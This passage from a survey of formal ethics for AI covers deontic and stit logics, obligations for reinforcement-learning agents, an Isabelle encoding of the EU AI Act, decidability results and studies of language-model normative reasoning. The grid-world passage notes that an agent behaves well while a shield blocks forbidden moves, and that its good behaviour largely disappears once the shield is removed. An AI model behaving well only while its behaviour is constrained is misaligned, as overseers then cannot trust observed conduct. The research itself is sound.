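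Another problem is that the dominance ought evaluates only the present action. Suppose you ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow, and you choose optimally today but do not visit. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that you then ought to visit tomorrow. But the theorem is almost empty, because it applies only if today's action guarantees a visit whatever you choose tomorrow. If you leave the choice until tomorrow, nothing guarantees a visit, so the theorem does not apply.

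### Learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy, which specifies what to do in each state, by trying to maximize its total reward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replace dominance with expected value. The value of an action K is

Q(K) = Σ P(m′ | K) × (the highest Q available at m′),

where m′ ranges over the moments that could come next. They also define a "strategic" ought. The agent strategically ought to see to A when A holds in every history that an optimal policy allows. Here A can itself be a statement about probability. This is a possibilist theory, since it assumes that the agent will go on choosing well.

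To check for a strategic obligation, the program finds an optimal policy, deletes every action outside it and runs a probabilistic model checker on what remains. In a test on a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions, checking each obligation took between 21 and 25 seconds on a laptop processor.

A second program changes a policy to satisfy a requirement. In the test case, a drone carries hazardous material to a hospital in wind that blows it off course 30 per cent of the time. The requirement is to avoid a playground with a probability of at least 75 per cent. At each step, the program can adjust the policy in the direction that most increases either the reward or the probability of avoiding the playground.

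| Policy | Expected reward | Probability of avoiding the playground |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 142 | near 0 |
| Average of the two directions | just under 110 | almost 1 |
| Safety direction below 75 per cent, reward direction above it | almost 120 | about 0.75 |

The program leaves the reward unchanged, so the drone still gets a higher reward for flying over the playground. By the paper's definition, it therefore has no strategic obligation to avoid the playground. Making the drone avoid it anyway may be good engineering, but the engineers imposed that requirement, and it does not follow from the drone's design under the logic.

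They also generated 24 small grid worlds in which the agent had to avoid coins even though coins were worth points. The agent did not know the rewards at first, and a "shield" blocked forbidden moves while the agent learned. With policy adjustments, the average probability of avoiding coins rose and then levelled off below the target. When the agent learned from rewards alone, that probability fell below 20 per cent once the shield was removed, so good behaviour under a shield is poor evidence of what the agent has learned.

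### The European AI Act in a theorem prover

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the companies that build, import and use AI systems. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak (2025) identifies what a logic would need to express in order to represent the Act: obligations, permissions, duties that arise when other duties are violated, agents, beliefs, time, exceptions and vague terms.

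The experiments used Isabelle, whose higher-order logic lets users define another logic inside it by treating each statement as a function that is true or false at each world. "A is obligatory" then becomes an ordinary claim about A at the ideal worlds, and users can reason about it with Isabelle's existing tools.

Carmo and Jones's dyadic deontic logic worked well. Lawniczak encoded part of Article 5, which bans practices such as harmful manipulation, and two duties that arise when a high-risk system does not comply. Isabelle proved the expected conclusions, and Nitpick found countermodels to incorrect ones. For the duties that arise from violations, Nitpick also found models in which all the rules held, which shows that those rules are consistent.

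The encoding still simplifies the law. Under Article 20, providers must act when they "consider or have reason to consider" that a system does not comply, but the formula depends on whether the system actually complies. Lawniczak also adds a rule against corrective action when a system complies, to match the form of Chisholm's puzzle, and concedes in a footnote that "need not" may be a better reading than "must not".

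Lawniczak also encoded van Berkel and Lyon's temporal deontic stit logic, with two agents. Isabelle proved most of the axioms and refuted none, but Nitpick found no model. Lawniczak concludes that the logic presumably has only infinite models and is unsuitable for formalizing the Act with existing tools.

The printed conditions rule out finite models. Every world must have a later world, the "later than" relation is transitive, and no world is later than itself. In a finite set, a chain of later worlds would eventually repeat a world, and by transitivity that world would be later than itself.

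This also makes the absence of refutations weak evidence, because Nitpick refutes a formula by finding a finite countermodel, and none exists here. The printed code contains errors that Nitpick could not catch. The code defines "settled" as true in every world at every time, not just in every world of the moment. Its condition for the independence of agents is trivially true, because the world the agents are already in satisfies it.

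Lawniczak instead added agents to the dyadic logic. The better of the two versions gives each agent its own obligations and handles duties that arise from violations, but the models Nitpick found for it had at most two worlds. Its stit operator has only one axiom, that whatever an agent sees to is true, so it does not model choices.

### What a computer can decide

Model checking determines whether a formula is true in a given system. Testing rules for consistency or proving a theorem requires determining whether a formula has any model at all, which is much harder. For stit logic without time, the difficulty depends on whose actions the formulas describe.

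| Logic | Does a formula have a model? |
|---|---|
| Individual agency, one agent | decidable, NP-complete like S5 |
| Individual agency, two or more agents | decidable, NEXPTIME-complete |
| Group agency, three or more agents | undecidable |

*Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* proves the complexity results for individual agency. NEXPTIME contains problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, and its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Murakami's deontic logic includes individual stit logic, so it is at least as hard.

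Andreas Herzig and François Schwarzentruber proved the result for groups in 2008. The choices of three agents can be treated as the three coordinates of a point. Once two agents have chosen, only the third coordinate can vary. Operators for pairs of agents can therefore simulate S5³, a logic in which each operator varies one coordinate, and which Roger Maddux had already proved undecidable. Operators for single agents cannot do this, because fixing one agent's choice lets the other two coordinates vary together.

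Individual stit logic is decidable because a computer can determine whether a formula has a model by searching only models up to a certain size. According to *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms*, a formula of length m that has a model has one with at most 2ᵐ worlds. For a formula of length 20, this limit is already about a million worlds. An engineer who has a model of a particular car does not need this search. An automaton can also describe an infinite tree finitely, whereas Nitpick has to list every world.

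Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, argues from complexity results that "perfect moral machines are impossible". He gives the example of choosing the best salad from a salad bar. Ingredients that taste good separately may taste terrible together, so every combination has to be considered. With 30 ingredients and one second per combination, this takes about 34 years. Choosing a plan from many possible actions is hard for the same reason.

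The argument is convincing against the idea of a machine that finds the best action in every situation. But these results describe the worst case, so they do not show that a hospital robot with a short list of rules would face an intractable problem. People cannot consider every combination either, and Stenseke thinks this should also limit what a moral theory can reasonably require of them.

### Where the formulas come from

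All these methods start from formulas, which are slow to write by hand. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) tests whether language models can help. It divides laws into short provisions and has a model translate each into a logic whose rules allow exceptions. Such translations are hard to score because experts may disagree about the right formula. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalized the same traffic rule first as an obligation and then as a permission.

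*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests how well language models reason with norms. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) scored 100 per cent on several basic patterns of inference involving obligation and permission. On Ross's inference from "send the letter" to "send it or burn it", it scored 40 per cent, but 100 per cent when it was given examples or reasoned step by step. Logicians disagree about that inference, so the score partly measures agreement with the benchmark's answer. The benchmark does not test translation, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can translate a statute correctly.

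Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, translate a model's moral arguments into logic to test whether its answers are consistent. They wrote four scenarios and, for each scenario, three prompts for each of three approaches (deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics). Three small open models each answered all 36 prompts, giving 108 answers. Human annotators and agents based on Google's Gemini translated the answers into modal formulas. The researchers then compared the three answers that each model gave for the same scenario and approach.

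They report contradiction rates of up to 78 per cent. The highest rate comes from a scenario about lying to a mother with dementia who asks where her dead husband is, where seven of nine pairs conflicted under deontological prompts. Across the whole study, their tables show conflicts in 19 of 108 pairs, or about 18 per cent.

Even some of these conflicts are doubtful. In one answer about the mother from Meta's Llama model, the morality of the choice depended on motivations and consequences. In another, it depended on weighing honesty against harm. The translations are M ↔ B and M ↔ O(W ∧ E), where M means that the choice is morally correct. Nokhiz and colleagues infer B ↔ O(W ∧ E) and treat this as a conflict because B is a description and the other side is an obligation. But the formulas they list for the two answers are consistent, since all of them are true together in a model with a single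 world that is ideal by its own standards.

The prompts also differ in more than wording. In one prompt for the utilitarian version of a library funding case, supporting small branches would do the most good. In another, sharing funds evenly would reduce total library use. A consistent utilitarian should respond to that difference.

A prover such as Hyper could determine which pairs of answers contradict each other. Translating each answer twice would show how many of the conflicts come from the translation.
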